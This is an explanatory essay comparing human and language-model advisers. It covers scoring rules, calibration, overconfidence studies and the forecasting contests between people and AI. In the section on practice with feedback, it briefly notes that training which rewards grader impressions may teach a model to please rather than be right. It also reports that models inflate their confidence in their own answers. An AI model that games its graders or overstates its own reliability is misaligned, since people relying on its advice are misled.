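# Comparing the reliability of human and language-model advisers where ground truth is scarce

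## What makes advice reliable, and when can reliability not be checked?

An adviser here is anyone or anything that answers a question on which someone else must act. It can be a person, a panel of people, a language model (a computer program trained on large amounts of text to write text in reply), or a system built around one or more such models. The direct way to measure an adviser's reliability is to compare its past answers with ground truth, meaning answers known independently of the advisers. Anyone can do this for a weather forecaster by checking whether it rained the next day. For many of the questions people want advice on, ground truth is unavailable or arrives too late. Statisticians, psychologists and computer scientists have therefore developed indirect tests. They try advisers on similar questions with known answers, check whether one adviser's answers are consistent, score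 advisers against each other, or ask experts to rate the advice. How much such a test can establish depends on why the ground truth is missing.

Suppose a coastal town has a sea wall that stands 3 metres above mean sea level, and its council has to decide whether to raise it and by how much. The councillors could ask a coastal engineer, convene a panel, or ask a language model. Suppose the advice they get is to raise the wall to 4 metres.

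### What the recommendation contains

That one-sentence answer rests on different kinds of claims. Some are facts that an archive or a surveyor can settle, such as the height of the worst storm tide of the last century (2.7 metres) and of the ground behind the quay (1.9 metres). Others are forecasts, such as that the sea will top 3 metres at least once in the next ten years. A forecast becomes a resolved question, one with a known answer under criteria fixed in advance, if someone wrote down at the start which gauge counts and by what date. Even then, it is hard to show that a single probability was wrong. A flood that the engineer called 10% likely may happen even if 10% was the right estimate, so assessing the engineer's forecasts takes many of them and a scoring formula.

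The recommendation also contains a causal claim, for example that the extra metre would halve flood damage by 2060. The town will build only one wall, so nobody can observe the damage that would have occurred with the other. Analysts can estimate such effects from many similar towns, but an estimate depends on its own assumptions and does not provide ground truth for this town.

Conditional forecasts do not solve this problem, because the difference between them does not measure a policy's effect. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with mask mandates in the COVID-19 pandemic. Governments are more likely to impose mandates when deaths are high, so a forecaster convinced that masks save lives could still predict more deaths with a mandate than without one. The paper instead proposes asking what would happen if the policy took effect immediately with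 all else equal, and comparing that with a baseline. The forecasts then concern the policy's effect, but that effect still cannot be observed.

The advice also includes a value judgment that the safety of forty houses is worth a higher local tax and a lost view of the sea. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, discusses the philosopher Sarah McGrath's argument that nobody can at present identify moral experts, because there is no "independent check, one not itself subject to significant controversy", on who gets moral questions right. Sherman replies that a lack of identifiable experts does not make every opinion equally credible, since people can have good reason to think that false beliefs or money have distorted a view. McGrath concedes that the abolitionists had such a reason, given the financial interests behind the slave trade. The council can likewise discount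 the opinion of the hotel owner whose terrace would lose its view, and it can check the facts on which each side relies. Neither step provides a test of right and wrong that all sides would accept.

Advice combines several parts, so the outcome is a poor guide to its overall quality. If a town follows advice to build a 4-metre wall, and the wall stands for thirty years without a wave coming near the top, the advice may have been sound, or the town may have overpaid.

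### Four reasons why ground truth is scarce

Sometimes the answer comes too late to help with the decision. The council must sign a contract this year, but nobody will know the sea level of 2090 until then. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, add that good proxies for distant outcomes, meaning early signs that could stand in for them, are hard to find.

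A second reason is that nobody ever observes the quantity. The damage behind the unbuilt wall is one example. Another is a rate, such as the yearly chance that the water tops a given level, on which the height of a sea wall depends. Suppose the engineer puts that chance at 1%, the language model puts it at 2%, and, for simplicity, the years are independent. The probability of thirty years without a flood is then 0.99³⁰, about 0.74, if the engineer is right, and 0.98³⁰, about 0.55, if the model is. Thirty dry years would therefore favour the engineer's estimate by a factor of less than 1.4, even though the model's estimate implies twice as many floods to plan for. A conditional rate, such as the yearly chance of flooding once the sea has risen half a metre, is even harder to check, because a town where the sea has not yet risen that far has no years to count.

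Experts may also dispute the answer, and then the temptation is to count heads. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, shows when that works. Write X(H) for "expert X believes hypothesis H". By Bayes' rule, hearing X's opinion should multiply a listener's odds on H by

P(X(H) | H) / P(X(H) | not H).

Hearing that Y agrees should multiply them again, by

P(Y(H) | X(H) and H) / P(Y(H) | X(H) and not H).

If Y would agree with X nine times in ten when X is right and three times in ten when X is mistaken, the second factor is 9/3, or 3. If Y would agree just as often when X is mistaken, the factor is 1, and Y's agreement adds no evidence that X is right, however competent Y may be. Ten engineers who all rely on the same regional flood study therefore count for little more than one. The same may be true of two language models trained on much the same text.

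The remaining reason is that a question may be underspecified, meaning that it leaves out facts about the asker or the purpose on which the best answer depends. "Is 4 metres high enough?" is one example, because a boatyard with a twenty-year lease and a hospital meant to last a century need walls of different heights. Two good advisers who make different assumptions about the missing facts will disagree without either being wrong. Waiting helps when the answer is delayed, and sometimes when it is disputed, but not when the question is underspecified.

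### Being right, fitting together and repeating the same answer

The psychologist Kenneth Hammond sorted the standards for good judgment into two classes. *Introduction to the special issue* (Dunwoody, 2009) summarises them as correspondence criteria, which concern accuracy in predicting or judging events, and coherence criteria, which concern agreement with logic or another formal model. Coherence is useful where ground truth is scarce because it can be checked without knowing the outcome. If an adviser gives a 10% chance that the sea will exceed 3 metres this decade and a 15% chance that it will exceed 4, the two estimates can't both be right, because the sea can't exceed 4 metres without also exceeding 3.

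Checking an adviser's answers for coherence can show that some are wrong, but it cannot show that any are right, because coherent answers can all be wrong. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, give the example of an astrologer who reasons consistently, even eloquently, from the stars to human behaviour, but whose predictions have no link to what happens. Polonioli (2015), in *The uses and abuses of the coherence–correspondence distinction*, warns that writers after Hammond have changed the notions of coherence and correspondence and created confusion. In the narrow sense, coherence is a property of one adviser's judgments. Agreement between advisers is a separate matter, with the weakness that Goldman described.

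*Are language models rational?* (2024) raises two difficulties with requiring a language model to be coherent: the training text is not a coherent body of claims, and the probabilities inside a model are not probabilities of propositions, so it is unclear what would count as the model's degree of belief. The paper proposes an account of degrees of belief for language models and concludes that norms of coherence apply to some models but not others. The council does not need to settle whether these norms apply, because it has to act on the printed answers and cannot sensibly act on two that contradict each other. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that the models of that time often broke the rules of probability, in ways that resembled human errors.

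The word "reliable" hides another distinction. In the theory of measurement it usually means repeatable, giving the same result for the same case, while in ordinary speech it means something closer to accurate. A tide gauge bolted 30 centimetres too low is perfectly repeatable and always 30 centimetres out. For numerical estimates of one quantity the two senses meet in an identity:

mean squared error = (average error)² + variance of the answers.

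The gauge has a mean squared error of 30² + 0 = 900. An engineer whose estimates scatter around the true level with a standard deviation of 30 centimetres has the same mean squared error, 0 + 30² = 900. But averaging nine independent estimates from such engineers reduces it to 100, while nine readings from the gauge are no better than one. Repeating the question therefore reveals noise, the unwanted variation among judgments of the same case, but not a constant error.

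Noise, or random inconsistency in judgment, can make advice less accurate. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe a study in which 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The researcher, Lewis Goldberg, fitted a simple statistical formula to each clinician's judgments and applied it to new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were modelled on, apparently because a formula treats identical cases identically. Language models can also be inconsistent. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, warn that the same system can give very different results when it repeats a task, especially a complex one with many steps.

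### When does experience earn trust?

Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of intuition, and Klein had spent his studying fire commanders who made good decisions quickly. They set out to argue but found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust when two conditions hold. The environment must be regular, meaning that cues a person could notice have a stable relation to the events that follow. The expert must also have had a proper chance to learn those relations, through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

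Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions, and some of them detect dangerous infections before blood tests do. Stock pickers fail the first, because the market price already reflects any useful public cue. An environment can be regular even if its outcomes are uncertain. Poker qualifies because skill improves a player's bets, even though some of them still lose. Feedback can also mislead, in what the psychologist Robin Hogarth called a wicked environment. His example is an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid and felt their tongues to confirm them. The hunches kept coming true because he didn't wash his hands between patients and was spreading the disease himself.

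Kahneman and Klein also observe that expertise is usually "fractionated", meaning that the same professional has real skill at some tasks and none at others, often without noticing which are which. An oceanographer who forecasts tomorrow's storm surge finds out the next day whether the forecast was right, but has had no such feedback on intuitions about sea level in 2090, however regular the physics may be. Confidence doesn't show which judgments are skilled, because it tends to depend on how consistent the information is rather than how good it is. A long-range figure may still deserve trust if it comes from an explicit calculation, but the council then has to judge the calculation rather than the adviser's years of experience.

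The requirement for regularity applies fully to language models, since no learner can pick up cues that are not there. Where cues are weak, statistical formulas have often matched or beaten human judges. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, in which the formula did better in 63, the human judges did better in 8, and neither did better in 65. They attribute much of the formulas' advantage to consistency, which a language model may lack because its answer can change when the question is rerun or reworded.

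The second condition, practice with feedback, is harder to assess for language models. In its first stage of training, a model predicts the next piece of a text and is corrected immediately, billions of times over. Taken literally, this meets the condition better than any human expert's practice has. But the correction is based on what somebody wrote, so it is only as accurate as the writers were. Writers could only forecast the sea level of 2090, so the model can learn what oceanographers tend to predict but not whether they were right. Later training on graded tasks, such as mathematics problems with known solutions, does reward correct answers, but only on those tasks. Where the grade depends on someone's impression of an answer, training may instead reward whatever impresses the grader, which would give the model misleading feedback like the typhoid physician's. We would therefore expect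 a model's skill to be fractionated, with boundaries that may differ from a person's.

*Procedural Memory Is Not All You Need* (2025) argues that language models excel in kind environments, which have stable rules and clear feedback, but cannot cope with wicked ones, because they depend on the world continuing to resemble their training data. This argument rests on how models are built, and no measurement supports the claim that they cannot cope at all. It also applies better to a model working alone than to one that can search for current news. The argument leaves out learning from what others have found, a route to competence that Larrick and Feiler stress in people. Medical students, for example, start from the findings of thousands of earlier studies. A model trained on text starts from much of the same knowledge, though it also inherits the errors in that knowledge, which can last a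 long time (doctors trusted bloodletting for centuries). Larrick and Feiler also hold that book learning works best when practice with feedback follows it.

The two conditions are therefore more useful for asking how a particular model was trained than for judging models in general. Outsiders can seldom answer that question, because developers disclose little. However, a model can be tested on a thousand questions in an afternoon, and no coastal engineer will sit such a test, so the model's record on checkable questions is much easier to establish.

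### What a fair comparison has to match

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the result of a comparison can depend on its conditions. The researchers turned 304 difficult published medical cases into exercises in which the diagnostician starts with a few sentences and must ask for every further finding. Their system, built on OpenAI's o3 model, diagnosed 80% of cases correctly. Twenty-one practising doctors, with a median of twelve years' experience, averaged 20% on the 56 most recent cases, and the best scored 41%.

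The doctors and models began with the same summary and put their questions to the same automated record-keeper, but their conditions differed in other ways. All the doctors were generalists, and many of them would have referred such cases to a specialist. The researchers barred them from search engines because the answers were online, but this also kept them from the reference works they would normally consult. The doctors worked alone and spent about twelve minutes on each case, whereas the system simulated a panel of five doctors with different roles. Nori and colleagues themselves ask whether the system should be compared with one physician or a hospital team.

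Whether to compare advisers under equal restrictions or as they would actually work depends on the purpose of the comparison. Equal restrictions help to show which adviser has more ability of its own. A council choosing whom to ask needs to know how well the engineer performs with colleagues, software and two weeks, and how well the model performs with search and its other tools. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing AI systems with their built-in tools, though they acknowledge that this makes a model appear more intelligent when it is given a calculator. The diagnosis study shows why a report should give both figures. The o3 model already scored 78.6% on its own, so the simulated panel added little accuracy, but it cut the cost of tests from about $7,850 a case to about $2,400.

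A fair comparison also needs to match the advisers' time and effort. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human experts at choosing research experiments, gave both sides the same computing budget, hours and AI coding assistant, and paid the experts to read up on the field beforehand. Its human score for each task is the best of two or more attempts. This standard is hard for the AI systems to meet, and it makes human advice look better than a client should expect, since a client has to pick an expert before knowing whose attempt will be best.

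Published evaluations also tend to underrate language models. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models and found that the typical paper tested a model well behind the best one available at the time. The gap is about a third as large among papers that state when they ran their tests, so its exact size is uncertain. The failures in reporting are clearer. Only 21% of the full-text papers on models with a switchable reasoning mode disclosed whether it was on, and about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how many people took the human version of a test and how that version differed from the model's.

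Both advisers should also get the same question in the same words, as the mask example shows, and the same information as of the same date. Researchers who don't want to wait for outcomes test models on past events, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes how the outcome can leak in, so that a model appears to predict what it has in effect already read. The sound procedure is to ask everyone before the answer exists and score the forecasts once it is known. A council can do that with next winter's storm tides, but not with the sea level in 2090, which won't be known for decades.

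## How is a probability scored once the answer is known?

Suppose that in October the council asks the engineer and the language model how likely the water at the harbour gauge is to rise above 2.5 metres before April. By April the council will know the outcome and will need a rule for turning each stated probability into a score. It can then average the scores over many such questions.

### Scores that reward honesty

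The most common rule is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. Write p for the stated probability, and let o be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score for one question is

(p − o)²

and lower is better. Certainty earns 0 when it proves right and 1 when it proves wrong, while an adviser who always says 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens.

Squaring the error has a purpose. Suppose the engineer believes the chance is q but considers stating some other number p. The score the engineer should then expect is

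q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The engineer's answer does not affect q(1 − q). The other term is zero if p equals q and positive otherwise, so the engineer gets the best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call a rule with this property strictly proper. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) notes that the distance between p and o is not a proper penalty. Its expected value, q + p(1 − 2q), is linear in p, so an engineer who believes 70% would do best to say 100%.

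The logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the adviser gave to what happened. The two scores differ most when an adviser is confident and wrong, because the logarithmic score has no limit, as *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) points out.

| Probability stated for an event that then happens | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
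| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0% | 1 | infinite |

The choice between the Brier and logarithmic scores matters for rare floods. If the true chance of a flood is 1% and an adviser says 0.1%, the mistake raises the adviser's expected Brier score by less than 1%, but the expected logarithmic score by about 25%. But a single forecast of 0% for something that happens makes the adviser's average logarithmic score infinite, however good the other forecasts were.

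### What the average hides

Suppose seven of ten events happen. Adviser A said 70% for every event. Adviser B said 90% for five events, four of which happened, and 50% for the other five, three of which happened. A's score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49)/10 = 0.21. B's is (4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 + 5 × 0.25)/10, which is also 0.21.

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way to take such averages apart. Group the forecasts by the probability stated. Let group k contain n of the N forecasts, all stating f, and let the event happen in a share d of them. Let D be the share of events that happened overall. Then

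Brier score = D(1 − D) + average of (f − d)² − average of (d − D)²,

where each group counts in proportion to its size. The term D(1 − D) is the score of someone who knew the overall frequency and stated it every time, and it serves as a measure of how difficult the questions were. The middle term is miscalibration, the gap between what the adviser said and how often it happened. The last term is discrimination, which lowers the score when the adviser's groups turn out differently from one another.

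D(1 − D) is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for both advisers. A's events happened exactly as often as A predicted, so A has no miscalibration, and with only one group A has no discrimination either. The events B put at 90% happened 80% of the time, and those B put at 50% happened 60% of the time. Each rate differs by 0.1 from both B's forecast and the overall rate of 0.7. Squaring these differences gives B 0.01 of miscalibration and 0.01 of discrimination, which cancel.

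The council should probably prefer B. It could learn to read B's 90% as 80% and B's 50% as 60%, which would have lowered B's score to 0.20. Relabelling can't improve A's forecasts, because A never distinguished one case from another. An adviser can achieve A's perfect calibration just by looking up how often floods have happened and repeating that number every winter. Those forecasts would be honest, but they wouldn't tell the council which winter to buy sandbags for. A council that had to use the numbers as given might still lean slightly towards A, whose logarithmic score is 0.611 against B's 0.619, because that rule penalises B's one confident miss more heavily.

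Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, note that if two forecasters have the same Brier score, neither can be better on both calibration and discrimination. They also warn that decomposing the score into these components works poorly for mixed sets of questions. Unlike the overall frequency of rain, the overall frequency of "yes" across questions about elections, epidemics and share prices depends on how the questions happen to be worded. Rewording "Will the wall hold?" as "Will the wall fail?" can change the components without changing any forecast. They propose averaging the results over the possible ways of labelling the outcomes.

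### Calibration error and its bins

Tests of language models often report a simpler figure, expected calibration error. The analyst sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the absolute difference between average confidence and the share correct in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Adviser B's confidence is off by 10 percentage points in both groups, so B's expected calibration error is 0.10.

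That result depends on the bins. If all ten of B's forecasts go into one bin running from 50% to 100%, the average confidence and the share that happened are both 70%, so the measured error is zero. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) reports that binning also underestimates the error in real data, with as many as 15 bins. Very narrow bins overstate it. With one forecast in a bin, even a well-calibrated 70% forecast is always out by either 30 or 70 points. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) describes the choice of bins as a trade-off between bias and variance, made worse because most answers crowd into one or two bins at the confident end. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found similar crowding in OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which mostly stated values such as 90, 95 and 100, and found that going from 10 bins to 20 could change the model's measured error by about 13%.

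A low calibration error doesn't imply a good adviser either, for the reason A illustrates. According to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a model that gave its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer would have a calibration error of zero, even though its confidence would be the same for right and wrong answers. GLiDE, a small model trained to make quick decisions, is a milder case. *GLiDE* (2026) reports that it had the lowest calibration error of the ten top-ranked models on its leaderboard, at 2.0%, but a slightly worse Brier score than three rivals whose accuracy was about one percentage point higher.

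### Scoring a range

A sea wall's height depends on quantities such as the highest tide, so the council will often want a range. The engineer might say, with 95% confidence, that next winter's highest tide will be between 2.0 and 2.6 metres. The obvious test is coverage, the share of an adviser's ranges that contain the true value. For 95% ranges, coverage should be about 95%. The calibration score in Roger Cooke's method for weighting experts starts from a similar count.

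Coverage is easy to fake. An adviser could answer "between 0 and 100 metres" nineteen times and "between 50 and 51 metres" the twentieth, and would cover the truth exactly 95% of the time. The Winkler interval score prevents this by charging for width as well as for misses. For a range meant to contain the truth with probability 1 − α, it is

width + (2/α) × distance by which the truth falls outside.

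For a 95% range, α is 0.05 and each centimetre of miss adds as much to the score as 40 centimetres of width. If the highest tide is 2.7 metres, the engineer's range scores 0.6 + 40 × 0.1 = 4.6. A colleague's wider range of 1.5 to 3.0 metres scores 1.5, which is better.

An adviser can also state a whole probability distribution for the tide's height. The continuous ranked probability score is then calculated by taking the adviser's probability that the tide stays below each possible level, computing the Brier score for that probability, and adding up the results across all levels.

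### How many questions are enough?

Luck can change these scores a good deal. Suppose every event has a 70% chance of happening and adviser A says 70% each time. Over ten questions, A has about a 15% chance of scoring 0.29 or worse, which is worse than always saying 50%, and about the same chance of scoring 0.13 or better. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, cites a calculation in which a forecaster with substantial random error still beat a perfect one in 24% of 50-question tournaments. Even with hundreds of questions, Lu's own tests had standard errors of about 0.01, much larger than the gap between the two best models, which scored 0.135 and 0.139.

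Comparing scores from different sets of questions is worse still, because some questions are easier. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), the computer scientist Kevin Murphy found that differences between questions accounted for 62% of the variation in forecasting scores. Murphy therefore gives every forecaster the same questions, takes the difference in score on each one, and redraws the questions at random thousands of times to see how much the average difference varies. Murphy's system led xAI's Grok 4.20 by 1.4 points on about 200 shared questions, but that lead could easily have been due to chance.

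Those points are on the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, introduced for ForecastBench, a running comparison of human and machine forecasters. It is

100 × (1 − √Brier score),

so that 100 means perfect foresight, 50 matches always saying 50%, and 0 means being certain and wrong every time. Advisers A and B both get 54. It is tempting to read this as the percentage of questions they got right, but it isn't. A forecaster who said 51% for everything that happened and 49% for everything that didn't would be on the right side every time and score 51.

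Because of the square root, the same improvement in Brier score also adds more to the index when the score is already good. Improving from 0.25 to 0.24 adds 1 point, while improving from 0.05 to 0.04 adds 2.4. Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that the index was strictly proper, but corrected this after readers objected that on a single question it is the absolute error in another form and so rewards exaggeration. This incentive nearly vanishes over ten or more independent questions. Rankings by the index match rankings by Brier score as long as the analyst averages the Brier scores before taking the root.

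### Overconfidence in stated probabilities

People tend to be overconfident, but how much depends on the task. They tend to be overconfident on hard questions and are often underconfident on easy ones, a pattern that Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described in 1977. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, looked for the same pattern in eleven models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from law-school admission tests and underconfident on science trivia.

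One of their tests avoids the problem of luck. Given a person's sex and current age, a model guesses the age at which they will die and states the probability that the guess is within a certain number of years of the truth. Official life tables supply the actual probability, so the researchers could compare the model's stated probability with that rather than with a single death. When a guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34%, while the actual probability was 10%. The models that reason at length before answering had an average calibration error of 0.04 on this test, compared with 0.15 for the others.

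Michael and colleagues think the simplest explanation for the hard–easy pattern, in both people and models, is noise. If confidence follows difficulty only loosely, it will fall too little when questions get harder and rise too little when they get easier. The average gap between confidence and accuracy would then depend on the difficulty of the questions as much as on the adviser. An adviser who seems underconfident on trivia may still be overconfident about sea level in 2090.

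Measurements on newer models fit this. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5 were fairly well calibrated when labelling texts for social scientists, with median calibration errors of 0.066 to 0.075. The other 16 language models all had errors above 0.157. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave almost every answer on a question-answering test a confidence of 90–100%. Those answers had an average confidence of 98.5%, and 82.9% of them were right.

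The gaps widen when models predict whether they will complete a long task. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked three models for their chance of completing a computing job before they began it. All three were overconfident, by 13 to 41 percentage points, and the two smaller models were worse than the large one. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open mathematical conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Its average stated chance across the 87 conjectures that survived an audit was 62%, but it settled only nine (10%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time, or the 0.093 it would have scored by giving its actual success rate every time.

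Yet the model ranked the conjectures better than chance. In a random pair of one settled and one unsettled conjecture, the settled one had the higher stated chance about 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The model settled four of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. A mathematician deciding what to try next could use that ranking and ignore the percentages. The size of the overconfidence is less certain than it looks, because a model that keeps only the problems it rates highly tends to keep those it has overrated, and because some of the nine successes shared a method.

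A model's stated confidence in an answer can also depend on who appears to have given it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models for their confidence in each of four options, only one of which could be right, so the four figures should add up to 100%. They added up to between 135% and 243% when the answer appeared to come from the user, and to between 198% and 315% when it appeared to come from the model itself. An adviser may therefore be a poor choice to check its own recommendation.

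### Ranges that are too narrow

Models do worse with ranges. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, gave small models estimation puzzles, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, and found that their 99% ranges contained the answer about 65% of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level barely raised that share. GPT-4o-mini's 90% ranges contained the answer 63% of the time, and its 99% ranges did so 64% of the time. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model bases its range on only some of the possibilities it has inferred and leaves out the extremes. That would explain why the results barely changed, but it remains a hypothesis.

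Puzzles of this kind are far from what a council would ask. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) used more relevant questions, asking for 178 statistics computed from real data on health, pay and company finance, such as the average weight of American adults with a particular combination of conditions. Few of these figures are likely to have been published, so a model has to estimate them from what it knows. Six models, none newer than 2025, each gave a probability distribution for each statistic, which the researchers compared with an estimate from a handful of real cases. Overall, a model's answer was about as accurate as an estimate from five cases. OpenAI's o4-mini was more accurate than a five-case sample on 74% of the health statistics, 51% of the finance ones and 37% of those on pay. Combining o4-mini's distributions with real data improved the estimates, but across all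 the models confidence was only weakly related to accuracy.

In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) tested whether a bigger model or more reasoning would help. They put 400 questions of a similar kind to eleven models and ran nine of them at up to three levels of reasoning effort. The models' 95% ranges contained the truth between 9% and 44% of the time. Bigger models did clearly better, with Claude Opus 4.5's ranges containing the truth 43% of the time and those of the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 under 10%. More reasoning effort made the ranges somewhat wider but had no consistent effect on accuracy or coverage, though GPT-5.2's typical error fell from 71% to 39% between low and medium effort. Several models also declined to answer many questions at low effort, so their low-effort scores come from an easier set. These findings don't contradict the life-table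 result, because Michael and colleagues were comparing different models, and the reasoning ones may have been better in other ways too.

The newest study, *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026), had twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, analyse data with code. The researchers generated the data, so they knew the true size of each effect. Across 2,231 estimates, ranges meant to contain the truth 95% of the time did so 39% of the time, and Astra's did so 46% of the time. Coverage was 79% when the data were clean and 29% when the measurements were noisiest. In 72% of the misses, the central estimate was acceptable but the range was too narrow, and typically needed to be 2.7 times as wide.

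Most of those ranges came from standard statistical formulas, which account for sampling error but usually not for the chance that the analyst has corrected the measurements badly. A human analyst who relied on these formulas would probably make the same mistake. Psychologists have long found that people's intuitive ranges are also too narrow. These four studies measured models against the truth rather than against people, so they don't show whether models or people give worse ranges.

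Ranges that are too narrow can be corrected. In conformal prediction, the analyst takes questions with known answers, measures how far the truth fell from the adviser's estimates or outside the ranges, and widens later ranges to match. Epstein and colleagues reached 99% coverage this way, and Hobor and colleagues came near 95% in most cases. Hobor and colleagues describe the ranges as stretched two to five times, but their formula adds two to five full widths on each side of the estimate, which makes the new ranges roughly four to ten times as wide as the old. They also recommend at least 15 answered questions for each model and subject. The council could collect those for winter tides, but it has none for the sea level in 2090, and the statistical guarantee holds only if the new question resembles the old ones.

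## Who forecasts better on questions that get answered, people or language models?

The best AI forecasting systems are now about as accurate as panels of the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months, but most systems are still clearly worse. The evidence comes mainly from two ongoing contests. ForecastBench compares people and models that answered different questions, while FutureEval gives both the same questions.

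### ForecastBench and the parity claim

Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) designed ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, to test models only on questions whose answers did not yet exist. Every two weeks, their software produces a new set of questions, currently 500. Half are market questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and from other forecasting sites. One asks whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The software writes the other half, the dataset questions, by filling in templates with data from public databases. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in a given month than its monthly average over the past year. Each dataset question requires up to eight forecasts, for dates between a week and ten years ahead.

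In July 2024, about 40 superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, and 500 members of the public answered the same 200 forecasting questions. The superforecasters' median forecast was more accurate than the best model's (p < 0.001), while the best models roughly matched the public's median. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports that the public had dropped from second place to 22nd by October 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was then the best model, with a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better).

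GPT-4.5 came out seven months after the superforecasters made their forecasts, and they answered different questions, so their raw scores could differ just because one set of questions was easier. For market questions, the benchmark corrects for this by subtracting the market's Brier score. Suppose the coastal engineer scores 0.10 on questions where the market scored 0.12, and a model scores 0.08 on other questions where the market scored 0.07. The model has the better raw score, but the engineer beat the market by 0.02 and the model fell short by 0.01.

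Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute fits a statistical model in which

score = forecaster's effect + question's effect + chance.

If an older language model answered both sets of questions and did worse on the first, the first set was probably harder. A series of such models makes it possible to compare GPT-4.5 with the superforecasters, but the comparison becomes less reliable as the years pass.

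In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that it could no longer distinguish the accuracy of several systems from that of superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, searches for news, collects forecasts from several language models and has another model weigh their reasoning. The institute tested the hypothesis that each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None of these values is low enough to reject equal accuracy, but they don't establish it either, because a test with too few questions can miss a real gap.

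On market questions alone, Cassi's system became the first to rank above the superforecasters. On dataset questions, a preliminary leaderboard placed 17 systems above them. The institute warned that its human forecasts dated from 2024, that its statistical method for comparing AI systems with those forecasts grows less reliable over time, and that rankings could change as more questions resolve. It described the results as more consistent with parity than with a lead for AI.

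The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, which would make most of this extrapolation unnecessary. It does not appear to have published any results from it by early December.

### The same questions for both sides

In FutureEval, the online forecasting platform Metaculus compares people directly with competing AI systems ("bots") by having ten of its professional forecasters ("Pros") answer the same questions. In spring 2026 there were 99 questions, on subjects from petrol prices to elections. The Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered in the last hour and a half of that time and could not see what the Pros had said.

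Metaculus compares a team of ten bots with the team of ten Pros. It picks the bots by their scores on other questions, which the Pros did not answer, so a bot can't join the team through lucky guesses on the questions that count. On yes-or-no questions each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. If the event happens, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability),

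and if it doesn't, the formula uses the probabilities of "no". Zero means a draw, and a negative average means that the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
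| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

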